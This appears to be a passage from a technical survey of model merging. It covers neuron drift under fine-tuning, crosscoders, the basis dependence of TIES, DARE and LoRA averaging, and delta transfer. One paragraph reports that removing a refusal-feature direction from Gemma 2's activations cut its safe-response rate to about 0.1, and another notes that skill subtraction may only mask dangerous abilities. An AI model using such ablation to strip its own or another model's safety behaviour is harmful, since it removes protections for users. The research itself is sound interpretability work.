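In *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-101, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, on five smaller datasets of aircraft, birds, cars, dogs and food. They ran 3,000 validation images through the network before and after fine-tuning, then paired each fine-tuned neuron with one original neuron to minimize the total difference in activations within pairs. The share of fine-tuned neurons paired with the original neuron in the same position estimates how many kept their roles.

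Neurons kept their roles throughout the network only on the dog dataset, whose breeds are all in ImageNet. Roles changed slightly on the bird dataset, which partly overlaps with ImageNet. On the aircraft, car and food datasets, some neurons throughout the network matched a different neuron better than their own pre-fine-tuning versions, and mismatches tended to increase with depth. This happened even though the training penalised weights for moving away from their starting values.

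The researchers also tried penalising changes in activations during fine-tuning. One version held each neuron to its own old activations, and another let neurons trade roles. Allowing trades raised accuracy on aircraft from 83.4% to 85.2%, but on dogs only from 77.2% to 77.4%, which fits the idea that neurons need to trade roles when the new task is unfamiliar. However, a cruder penalty that ignored which neuron was which reached 84.7% on aircraft, so much of the gain may come from constraining the network less tightly.

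*Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023), a later study, seems to contradict these results. The researchers wanted to protect watermarks, which are signatures that a model's owner hides in its weights and that a thief could scramble by reordering the neurons. They shuffled one layer in each of nine vision networks, trained the networks further, and matched each neuron to the original neuron with the most similar incoming weights. This recovered the full original order in all nine, even after extra training equal to 10% of the original run.

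Part of the explanation is that this extra training continued the original task, while ResNet-101 had to learn new categories. The two studies also measured different things. If a neuron has incoming weights $w$ and receives activations $h$, its input before the nonlinear step is $w\cdot h$. Fine-tuning changes this by

$$\Delta w\cdot h'+w\cdot(h'-h)$$

where $h'$ stands for the activations that arrive after fine-tuning. Comparing weights detects only $\Delta w$. The second term comes from changes in earlier layers and can be large even if the neuron's own weights haven't moved at all. That would also explain why the mismatches tended to increase with depth.

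Pairing neurons by their activations can also indicate a swap that didn't happen. Suppose two neurons both respond to wheels, one with strength 1 and the other with strength 2. If fine-tuning doubles the first response and halves the second, the procedure will pair each fine-tuned neuron with the other neuron from the original model, although both still detect wheels.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons in an image classifier whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the inputs they examined, although their incoming weights had a similarity of only −0.02. They also tried to identify neurons by ranking their outputs on a specially designed input, but after 1% of extra training this method misplaced 90% of them. Designing a separate input for each neuron worked, but took far more memory and computation.

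The weight comparison suggests that sibling models don't need their neurons reordered before merging, at least after light training. But the activation comparison supports Chaichana and colleagues' concern that a weight may come to multiply a different signal, at least when a vision network learns unfamiliar categories.

### Hidden neurons in language models

Related language models keep recognisable neurons. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that checks whether two models have a common origin by matching their hidden activations. The test statistic was below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ for every related pair and behaved like a random number between 0 and 1 for independent pairs. But the test works even if someone has deliberately reordered the neurons, so it can't show that they stay in the same positions.

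Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, compared neurons at the same positions in eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each copy to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. The fine-tuning was heavy, with 5 to 10 million sentence pairs per copy and all the weights free to change. For every hidden neuron, they measured the share of tokens (words or parts of words) on which it was active. In the middle and upper layers, the lists of these rates typically had a cosine similarity above 0.98 between copies. Gain and colleagues conclude that the models didn't develop separate groups of neurons for different languages.

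That conclusion seems reasonable, but the 0.98 similarity is weaker evidence about individual neurons than it appears. A neuron could be active on 30% of tokens in both models but respond to entirely different tokens in each. The similarity also tends to be high because rates are never negative. Two lists of unrelated rates spread evenly between 40% and 60% would have a similarity of about 0.99. Shuffling one model's neurons and repeating the comparison would show how much of the 0.98 depends on position.

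The researchers also counted language-specific neurons, which are often active but mainly for one or a few of the four language pairs. While the models wrote English translations from Hindi, the number specific to Hindi rose from 1,680 before fine-tuning to 3,472 after, mostly in the upper layers. The text at this stage is English, so these neurons must be sensitive to the source language. While the models read Tamil, the number specific to Tamil rose from 950 to 2,562, mostly near the first layer.

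The changes were smaller and less consistent in the opposite direction. The count rose only from 697 to 743 while the models wrote Hindi, and it fell from 686 to 328 while they read English to translate it into Bengali. Fine-tuning therefore changed how selective or how active some neurons were. But these groups make up less than 1% of the model's roughly 400,000 hidden neurons, and the counts don't show whether the original 1,680 neurons are among the later 3,472.

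Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, found much more change in a much smaller model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 1,024 hidden neurons on English text and Python code. They then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories, and merged the two fine-tuned models. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the hidden neurons of each of the four models, with room for 16,384 features. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of some feature in the next model.

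By this standard, 959 of the base model's features persisted into either fine-tuned copy, about 6% of the autoencoder's dictionary. A feature that responds to variable assignments, such as "x = 5", was present in all four models. A feature for Python's error handling disappeared in the copy fine-tuned on Lua, where its closest match had a correlation of only 0.41. Horn and Elliott traced 1,210 of the merged model's features back to the fine-tuned copies. Of these, 481 had persisted from the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning.

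The 6% figure probably overstates the change. Two autoencoders can split the same activations into different features, so some features may have disappeared only because the second autoencoder split the activations differently. Training two autoencoders on the unchanged base model would show how often this happens. But Horn and Elliott say their features matched less well than they would between two similar models trained on identical data, which suggests that fine-tuning made a real difference. The model also had only one layer and little pretraining, so it may have had few general features worth keeping.

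### The coordinates between layers

Applying one autoencoder to both models avoids mismatched dictionaries. It also tests whether the models share coordinates, because the autoencoder detects each feature along a fixed direction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They then applied these autoencoders to the models' chat versions, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions.

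The autoencoders worked almost as well on the chat models. Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. Autoencoders trained on the chat models themselves did about 9% better. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't cause rotations like the ones McCann found between models trained from different random seeds, which should help anyone adding or stacking the deltas of chat models.

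Two models may share a direction that becomes active on different inputs in each. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the activations of the base and chat models had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of the total. The autoencoder describes each activation with 100 features. Judging by the overlap they report, only about 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same in both models on these tokens. Overlap on the remaining tokens is probably higher.

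To study refusals of harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B, for example, the researchers listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to such requests in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. When they built a direction from the chat model's list and removed it from the activations, the share of responses that a classifier judged safe fell from 1.0 to about 0.1. With the base model's list, it fell only to about 0.7. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly makes existing features respond to new inputs, a change they call feature drift.

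A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together so that their features can be compared. Each feature has one activation level for both models but a separate direction in each. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. With the training penalty from earlier work, 3,176 of more than 70,000 features appeared only in the chat model.

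Most of those features were not specific to the chat model. The penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the base model still uses it a little. The crosscoder can also represent one shared feature twice, once for each model, without increasing the penalty. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features largely solved both problems.

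The duplicates included 109 pairs in which a feature that seemed unique to the chat model had nearly the same direction as one that seemed unique to the base model. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different text. Both models therefore had the direction but used it in different contexts, which agrees with the refusal experiment.

Crosscoders still can't reliably count kept, changed and new features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to other inputs. Their improved rule also favours shared features, since a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) removes this bias by reserving some features for each model in advance, but the number reserved partly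 determines the result. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which concerns narrow fine-tuning, notes that standard crosscoders don't enforce a separation between shared and model-specific features during training. Researchers sort the features afterwards by comparing the lengths of each feature's directions in the two models.

A crosscoder learns a separate direction for each model, so it could classify a feature as shared even if fine-tuning had rotated it. Anyone who wants to merge the models would need to compare the two directions to see whether the feature still lies along the same coordinates.

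### Heavier fine-tuning

Chat models seem to keep the coordinates of their base models, but the translation models diverged more. Gain and colleagues compared each layer's outputs across siblings using CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotations. In the first 12 layers, the similarity was at least 0.99. The table gives the average similarity at the last layer between the model for each language and its three siblings that translate in the same direction.

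| Language | From English: reading English | From English: writing the language | Into English: reading the language | Into English: writing English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Telugu | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The sibling models' last layers are fairly similar on English text and much less similar on text in the other languages. Rotated axes can't explain the low scores, so no shared set of axes could make these layers equivalent. But the scores don't necessarily mean that neurons have swapped roles, because the last layer prepares the prediction of the next word, and a model trained to write Hindi should predict different words from one trained to write Tamil.

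The divergence contributes to poor merges. When the researchers merged the four models that translate from English, the best merge had an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 3.6, compared with 18.2 for the separate models. Replacing the merge's last five layers with those of the matching separate model raised the score to 7.2, while replacing five random earlier layers raised it to only 4.2. About three quarters of the gap between the merge and the separate models remained, so the last layers were only part of the problem.

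The amount of training may matter less than how unfamiliar the new task is. Li, Grandvalet and colleagues used the same network and method for all five datasets, yet the neurons' roles stayed fixed on the dog dataset and changed on the aircraft dataset. Very long training could still be a separate risk, since McCann found partial rotation over the course of pretraining.

### An experiment that would settle the question

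None of these studies compares two siblings neuron by neuron on the same inputs and then checks whether the result predicts how well entry-wise edits work. Someone could do this with a legal model and a code model by running the same legal, code and general texts through both. One could score how comparable the entry in row $i$, column $j$ of an MLP block's first matrix is in models A and B by

$$s_{ij}=\operatorname{corr}\big(h_i^{A},h_i^{B}\big)\cdot\operatorname{corr}\big(x_j^{A},x_j^{B}\big)$$

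where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $x_j$ is the value of coordinate $j$ of the residual stream, and negative correlations count as zero. A score near 1 means that the entry connects the same two signals in both models.

The next step would be to merge the models twice, each time using sign election on some entries and plain addition on the rest. The first merge would use sign election on high-scoring entries, and the second would use it on an equal number of low-scoring entries of similar size. If drift makes entry-wise edits unreliable, the first merge should work better. If sign election did harm even on high-scoring entries, drift couldn't be the reason, and mixing would be a more likely one.

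It would be just as important to run a control in which sign election pairs each entry with a randomly chosen entry from the other model instead of its counterpart. If random pairing worked equally well, the method's success would come from something other than the meaning of positions, perhaps from removing some entries and keeping others at full size.

The translation models would be a good place to start, because TIES affected them very differently. Merging the four models that translate into English gave an average BLEU score of 22.1 with TIES and 21.4 with task arithmetic. For the four that translate from English, TIES scored 0.3 and task arithmetic 2.4. If drift explains the difference, entries should score clearly lower in the second group.

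## Which edits depend on the choice of basis

Even if neurons keep their positions during fine-tuning, mixed features remain a problem for methods that make a separate decision for each weight. They are not a problem for plain addition, because adding the deltas gives the same result in any basis.

### Addition is the same in every basis

To express a weight delta in a new basis, one multiplies it by an invertible matrix on each side, $P$ for the outputs and $Q^{-1}$ for the inputs. Doing this to several deltas and then combining them gives

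$$\sum_t \lambda_t\,P\,\Delta W^{(t)}Q^{-1}=P\Big(\sum_t\lambda_t\,\Delta W^{(t)}\Big)Q^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary combination written in the new basis, so converting it back gives the same merged model. This covers adding, subtracting and averaging, which use coefficients of 1, −1 and $1/N$. Only non-linear merging rules can therefore benefit from Core Space, as Panariello and colleagues note.

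The identity requires the same $P$ and $Q$ for every delta, so it offers no protection against drift.

The result of sign election depends on the basis. For example, a layer with one input and two outputs might have a delta of (3, −1) for task A and (1, 2) for task B. Sign election chooses the sign with the larger total at each position and averages the entries that have that sign. The first entries average to 2, and at the second position B's 2 outweighs A's −1, so the merged delta is (2, 2). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/$\sqrt2$ and (1, −1)/$\sqrt2$, the deltas become (1.41, 2.83) and (2.12, −0.71). Their signs still disagree on the second axis, but A's entry is now larger, so the same rule gives (1.77, 2.83), which is (3.25, −0.75) in the original coordinates.

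The last two columns of the table show how much of each task's change the merged delta contains, measured along that task's own delta.

| Merge | Result | Share of A's change | Share of B's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, in either basis | (2, 0.5) | 55% | 60% |
| Sign election, original axes | (2, 2) | 40% | 120% |
| Sign election, rotated axes | (3.25, −0.75) | 105% | 35% |

Both votes combine the same two deltas, but B dominates one result and A the other because the axes changed. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 analysis of models trained with reinforcement learning, describes a related problem. The models' deltas were nearly perpendicular, and the signs of their entries agreed no more often than chance. Where two trimmed deltas both kept an entry, the signs therefore conflicted about half the time, and TIES used the sign of the larger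 entry, which the paper calls arbitrary.

Trimming also depends on the axes. Keeping only the larger entry of task A's delta gives (3, 0) in the original coordinates. Doing the same in the rotated coordinates and then rotating back gives (2, −2).

DARE's random dropping depends less on the choice of basis. Its expected result is the full delta in any basis, and the total expected squared error is the same for any perpendicular axes. The basis does affect how that error is divided between the outputs. If DARE drops entries of task A's delta with probability one half, the error has a variance of 9 in output 1 and 1 in output 2. If it drops entries after the rotation, the variance is 5 in both outputs.

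The identity above holds because each delta is multiplied by a single coefficient across the whole matrix. Linearity alone isn't enough. A fixed mask, which sets chosen positions to zero, is linear, but it multiplies some entries by one and others by zero.

### The permutation argument

Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, argues that entry-wise rules cannot detect interference. Trimming, voting and dropping treat each entry separately, so rearranging the entries beforehand only rearranges the result. Xia points out that rearranging a delta's columns, however, changes its input directions entirely. Xia's method finds the input directions that each delta uses most, removes from every delta the directions that the other tasks use, and adds up what remains.

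As it stands, the step about columns doesn't support the conclusion. Let the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the main input directions of two deltas, and let $\Pi$ reorder the inputs of both in the same way. Their overlap is then

$$(\Pi V_A)^{\top}(\Pi V_B)=V_A^{\top}\,\Pi^{\top}\Pi\,V_B=V_A^{\top}V_B$$

which is what it was before. All the directions have moved, but they have moved together. Xia's method commutes with this reordering as well, so the property can't be what separates it from TIES. Reordering the columns of only one delta would change the overlap, but each entry would then meet a different partner, and the result of TIES would change too.

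A more drastic rearrangement rescues the argument. Consider these two deltas:

$$\Delta_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Task A's change responds only to input 1 and task B's only to input 2, so an input for one task doesn't trigger the other's change. Now swap the top right and bottom left entries in both matrices:

$$\Delta_A'=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_B'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

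Both changes now respond to the sum of the inputs, so any input that triggers one also triggers the other. In both pairs, the two deltas never have nonzero entries at the same position. TIES without further trimming therefore finds no conflict and returns a matrix of ones for both pairs. Xia is right that a rule of this kind can't distinguish the two situations. Plain addition can't either, since it also returns a matrix of ones.

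Real deltas overlap in this way. Xia compared the 16 strongest input directions of each pair of deltas across eight image classifiers fine-tuned from one model. The mean squared overlap was 0.179, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The average cosine similarity between the raw entries was only 0.083. Xia concedes that overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks conflict, because the same change may help both.

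Merging rules thus differ in how freely the axes can be chosen. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the results for addition, DARE and TIES in the next table. The other two rows follow because singular vectors rotate with the matrix.

| Rule | Changes of axes that leave the merged model the same |
|---|---|
| Adding, subtracting, scaling, averaging | Any invertible change |
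| Task Singular Vectors, Joint Null-Space Projection | Rotations of the inputs and of the outputs |
| Decom-Renorm-Merge, horizontal variant | Rotations of the outputs, but only reorderings and sign flips of the inputs |
| DARE | Reordering, flipping or rescaling single entries |
| TIES | Reordering or flipping single entries, and one common rescaling |

Reordering the axes preserves the probabilities of DARE's possible results, though not each random draw. Rotating the axes changes both those probabilities and the result of TIES. This matters most for the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

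### Adding a skill

Besides shared coordinates, addition mainly requires the network to respond in a simple way. Adding weights is exact, but the outputs of a deep network are not a linear function of its weights. If $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output for input $x$ with respect to the weights, task arithmetic relies on the approximation

$$f(x;\,W_{\text{base}}+\Delta_A+\Delta_B)\;\approx\;f(x;\,W_{\text{base}})+J(x)\,\Delta_A+J(x)\,\Delta_B$$

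Adding two fine-tuning deltas can activate a neuron that neither delta activates alone. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, and some text gives it an input of −1. The legal and code deltas each raise this input by 0.8. Either one alone brings it to −0.2, so the neuron still outputs zero, but together they bring it to 0.6 and the neuron activates. Changing the basis would not help, because the deltas have the same sum in every basis.

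Even if the response is perfectly linear, the code delta should also have little effect on legal inputs. Researchers call this weight disentanglement, where each delta changes the network's behaviour only on its own task. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) encourages it with a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the deltas of different tasks more nearly perpendicular. This is at best an indirect method, because the matrices $\Delta_A'$ and $\Delta_B'$ above are exactly perpendicular as lists of numbers, yet each still responds to every input meant for the other.

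Adding deltas has a clear justification when each model is trained for a single step of gradient descent from the base. With step size $\eta$, the delta for task $t$ is $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(W_{\text{base}})$, where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on that task, so the sum of the deltas is exactly one step of joint training on all the tasks. Longer training weakens this equivalence, since each model's later gradients are computed at its own weights. Crisostomi uses this link between deltas and gradients to explain why task arithmetic works and where it stops working.

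When Xia merged eight fine-tuned copies of the language model RoBERTa-large by plain addition, the average score was 59.70 with a scaling coefficient of 0.2 and 39.76 with a coefficient of 1. The smaller coefficient may help because it keeps the merged model closer to the base, where the linear approximation is better, but it also reduces ordinary overlap between tasks.

Most language models are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately, so the delta itself depends on the axes in use during training. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares small transformers that started out computing the same function but had rotated coordinates inside their attention heads. After training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Averaging two such models raised the loss by 0.052 nats, even after realigning them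 with the best rotation. Averaging models that differed only in training noise did not raise the loss. Copies of one base model start in the same coordinates, so they should resemble the models that differed only in noise.

### Subtracting a skill

Subtraction is as independent of the basis as addition, but subtracting one skill from a model trained on many also requires assuming that the model contains something like the separately trained delta, as one term in a sum. Ilharco and colleagues instead subtracted a toxicity delta from a base model that had never been fine-tuned on toxic text.

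Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested this on a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The policy had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, the researchers fine-tuned a specialist from the common base, subtracted the specialist's delta from the ten-skill policy, and ran all ten skills in simulation.

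Five of the skills dropped to a success rate of 15% or less when targeted, while the skills not targeted kept 57.8% of their original success on average. Three skills resisted removal, two of them completely. For the remaining two, the subtraction destroyed the target skill and nearly all the others. A random change of the same size removed skills much less effectively, so the direction of the delta mattered.

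The researchers then tuned the strength of the subtraction for each of the five removable skills and tested the edited models on new starting positions. The targeted skill failed in every trial. The other skills kept between 4% and 78% of their success, depending on the target, and four of the five edits reduced the success of at least one unrelated skill to zero.

Removing several skills at once went worse. With the coefficients reduced to keep the total change about the same size, subtracting two deltas left the skills that should have survived at 10%, and subtracting three or more left the policy unable to do anything. In another test, subtracting one delta left one unrelated skill at 100%, but also subtracting a second brought it to zero.

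The choice of coordinates is unlikely to explain these failures. Projecting the deltas to make them perpendicular didn't help either. The policy still collapsed at full strength, and the target skills partly survived at half strength. A strongly non-linear response is a more natural explanation. However, success in a robot task is all or nothing, and small errors accumulate over many movements, so a modest change in the network's outputs could also cause a sudden collapse.

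Subtraction may also hide a skill without erasing it. In a test with one skill, Wang and colleagues found that retraining quickly restored the behaviour, which they describe as consistent with masking. That would seriously limit the use of subtraction to remove dangerous abilities from models that others can retrain.

*Unmerge* (2026) doesn't need a separately trained specialist. Each training example changes a layer's weight matrix along the input that the layer received, so the layer's delta is built from the inputs it has seen. The method uses the inputs from the data to be forgotten to construct a second delta, which it subtracts from the first. It fits this second delta so that what remains acts on the activations like a delta trained without those data. Because the method fits this effect, it doesn't have to assume that the weights contain separate terms, and it doesn't rely on the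 meaning of any weight position.

### Masking and pruning

Masking depends on the choice of basis because a mask is a list of positions. RAM, for example, groups entries by how many models changed them noticeably, ignoring their signs. It was designed for fully trained reinforcement learning agents, whose deltas are sparse. But sparsity depends on the axes as well as the delta. The delta (1, 0) has one nonzero entry, but after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees it has two.

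Masks are best justified on hidden MLP neurons, because the architecture makes those axes special, and least justified on the internal components of a LoRA adapter. If $b$ is one column of $B$ and $a$ is the matching row of $A$, replacing them with $cb$ and $a/c$ leaves their product unchanged but divides the gradient for $b$ by $c$ and multiplies the gradient for $a$ by $c$. Ranking components by the size of these gradients can therefore produce different rankings for the same adapter.

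*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling the components of trained adapters can change which ones have the highest gradient scores without changing any predictions. In adapters for sentiment classification, typically only five of the twelve highest-scoring components stayed in the top twelve after rescaling. Converting the original and rescaled adapters to one standard form before scoring restored full agreement. A general mixing of components is harder to undo than a rescaling, so scoring the product $BA$ is safer.

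### Averaging LoRA factors

An adapter's factors $(B, A)$ and $(-B, -A)$ give the same weight delta, $BA$, because the minus signs cancel. Averaging the two deltas returns $BA$, but averaging the factors gives zero for both, so the merged model loses the skill the adapter added. If the second pair is instead $(4B, A/4)$, which also gives $BA$, averaging the factors makes the merged delta 56% too large.

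More generally, $(BR,\,R^{-1}A)$ gives the same delta as $(B,\,A)$ for any invertible matrix $R$. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) starts from this fact in its account of federated learning, in which many devices train their own adapters and send the factors to a server. The choice of factors is harmless when one person trains one adapter, but it affects the merged model when a server averages the factors.

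Agreeing on a standard form for each adapter doesn't fully solve the problem. Multiplying out two averaged factors gives

$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)=\tfrac14\big(B_1A_1+B_2A_2\big)+\tfrac14\big(B_1A_2+B_2A_1\big)$$

The second bracket combines each adapter's outputs with the other's inputs, and neither model learned these combinations. Li, Yang and colleagues note that these cross terms persist in federated learning even though all devices start each round from identical factors. If all devices freeze the same $A$ and train only $B$, averaging the $B$ matrices gives the exact average of the updates.

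*TwistedMerge* (2026) tested small adapters for an image classifier by rewriting their factors without changing any adapter's delta. The relative change in the merged delta was about 3.2 larger with naive averaging than with a method that first aligned the factors of all the adapters. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, a 2026 paper on combining preferences, proposes another alignment method, which rotates the singular directions of each delta to match a reference before averaging them. The method then multiplies the averages, which still mixes factors from different adapters unless all the adapters use the same input and output directions.

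The simplest remedy is to average the products. *Latent Merger* (2026) includes this among its baselines, followed by an SVD that compresses the average to the original adapter size. The compression loses some information, but the result no longer depends on how each product was factored. Users need to check which method their software uses. According to Li, Yang and colleagues, the "linear" option in Hugging Face's widely used fine-tuning library combines the factors rather than the products, and so do its TIES and DARE options unless the user selects the SVD-based versions. Without the SVD, TIES and DARE apply entry-wise decisions to coordinates that are arbitrary even within a single adapter.

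### Moving a delta to another base

Companies regularly release new versions of a base model, and reusing an old delta could save repeating the fine-tuning. The delta is still simply added to the base weights, but it has to share coordinates with the new base, which is no longer guaranteed.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the instruction-tuning delta of Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-following score rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the official Llama 3.1 chat model's 80.5. The school mathematics score rose from 56.6 to 79.8, compared with 86.5 for the official model. The two base models evidently share enough coordinates for the delta to work.

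The same researchers also took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on mathematics, and added each resulting delta to the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics for the last two checkpoints.

| What they added | To checkpoint 4 | To checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Delta from checkpoint 1 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Delta from checkpoint 2 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
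| Delta from checkpoint 3 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Delta from checkpoint 4 | – | 77.1 |
| Delta from checkpoint 5 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Deltas from nearby checkpoints worked almost as well as direct fine-tuning, or better, while those from early checkpoints more than halved the accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected bases. The results don't show whether the coordinates had rotated between the early and late checkpoints, as McCann's test on a much smaller model might suggest, or whether the late checkpoints needed a different change.

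Weight positions do not correspond across separately pretrained models. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) fine-tuned seven CLIP image models with the same architecture on eight tasks. Two runs from the same base on the same task produced weight deltas with an average cosine similarity of 0.42, compared with about 0.0002 for runs from different bases. A model's average accuracy was 59.85% without any delta, 59.91% with the summed deltas of the other six models, and 90.34% with its own.

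The foreign deltas did almost no harm either. With all seven deltas added together, the models still averaged 90.06%. Evidently, a merged delta can preserve a skill even when most of its terms use coordinates that have no meaning in the receiving model.

Researchers have tried several ways to translate a delta from one base model to another. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) finds a reordering that matches the neurons of the two base models and applies it to the delta. Each pair of base models needs to be matched only once, however many deltas one moves. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) instead looks for a new delta that links input and output activations as the old one does. This method also works between models of different sizes.

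*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) leaves the delta's entries in their original positions but uses a few examples to estimate the new model's loss gradient. It then keeps only the entries whose sign is opposite to the gradient's. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$ and $\Delta_i$ a remaining entry, each product $g_i\Delta_i$ is negative, and so is their sum, which is the predicted change in the loss. This works in any basis, although the choice of basis affects which part of the delta is kept. The method doesn't assume that positions correspond between the models, but the step must be small enough for the gradient to predict the change in loss well.

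Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid weight coordinates by recording how fine-tuning changes the similarity between a set of images and a set of text descriptions. This table has the same shape for every model, so they can add or subtract tasks learned by different models, then fit the target model's last layer to reproduce the effect. Adding two tasks from two other models achieved 80% and 74% of the gains available from the target's own tables. Subtracting a task lowered accuracy on that task by 35.2 percentage points and on an unrelated test by 4.5 points. But tables for the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47, so much of what fine-tuning does is specific to each model even when no weights are compared.

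## Whether shared-basis methods beat entry-wise ones, and why

The result of TIES depends on the axes used, so better axes should give better merges. Methods that use shared directions beat TIES on image classifiers, sometimes by more than ten points, but on language models they win some comparisons and lose others. Even where they win, the new axes may explain less of the gain than the methods' other steps.

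### Decom-Renorm-Merge against TIES

Chaichana and colleagues tested merging on two sizes of an image classifier fine-tuned on eight datasets, three smaller language models fine-tuned on six language tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with LoRA on five. The table gives average accuracy with every method at its default settings, as someone without validation data would use it. DRM-H uses output directions shared across the models, and DRM-V uses shared input directions.

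| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | DeBERTa | T5-Base | T5-Large | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.1 | 79.6 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 73.2 | 61.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.6 | 83.4 | 55.4 | 76.4 | 80.1 | 45.9 |
| TIES | 72.5 | 86.1 | 48.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 67.1 |
| TIES with DARE's random dropping | 71.1 | 85.9 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 67.6 |
| DRM-H | 77.5 | 88.0 | 66.9 | 73.6 | 74.5 | 69.5 |
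| DRM-V | 72.8 | 86.3 | 54.1 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 90.8 | 94.3 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 90.5 |

DRM-H beat TIES on all six models, by 1.8 to 18.2 points. The largest gap, on DeBERTa, is a little misleading because TIES did worse there than a plain average, which DRM-H beat by 9.3 points. Task arithmetic beat every other method on both T5 models, leading DRM-H by 2.8 points on T5-Base and 5.6 on T5-Large.

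Most of these results held after tuning on validation data. DRM-H still led the best simpler method by 3.9 points on ViT-B/32, 2.4 on ViT-L/14 and 9.8 on DeBERTa, and DRM-V led by 4.9 on Llama. But on T5-Large, tuned TIES scored 79.5, compared with 75.1 for DRM-H and 77.4 for DRM-V. For TIES, the search covered scaling coefficients only between 0.8 and 1.5. A lower coefficient might have helped on DeBERTa, where plain averaging, which makes a much smaller change, worked better.

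The advantage also depends on the number of models. Chaichana and colleagues merged ViT-B/32 models for subsets of the eight image tasks, using up to ten subsets of each size. DRM-H's lead over TIES was statistically significant with three or more tasks. With two tasks, a one-sided test for a lead gave a p-value of 0.996. Testing in the opposite direction would give about 0.004, so DRM-H was probably slightly worse. On this evidence, someone merging only a legal model and a code model has little reason to prefer DRM-H to TIES.

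### What the joint basis contributes on its own

Decom-Renorm-Merge changes the axes and also rescales each model's rows before trimming. To separate the effects of these two changes, Chaichana and colleagues removed one step of DRM-H at a time. They tested removing the rescaling on four models and removing the other steps on two.

| Version | ViT-B/32 | T5-Base | DeBERTa | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
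| TIES in the original coordinates | 72.5 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 67.1 |
| DRM-H without rescaling | 73.5 | 68.6 | 58.1 | 62.7 |
| DRM-H without trimming | 74.9 | 72.4 | – | – |
| DRM-H without sign election | 76.6 | 76.7 | – | – |
| DRM-H with ordinary averaging | 62.9 | 57.5 | – | – |
| Full DRM-H | 77.5 | 73.6 | 66.9 | 69.5 |

Averaged over the four models, TIES scores 65.0, the joint basis without rescaling scores 65.7, and the full method scores 71.9. The joint basis therefore adds about 0.7 points and rescaling adds about 6.2. The gain from the joint basis comes entirely from DeBERTa, since on the other three models the joint basis without rescaling averages 2.2 points below TIES.

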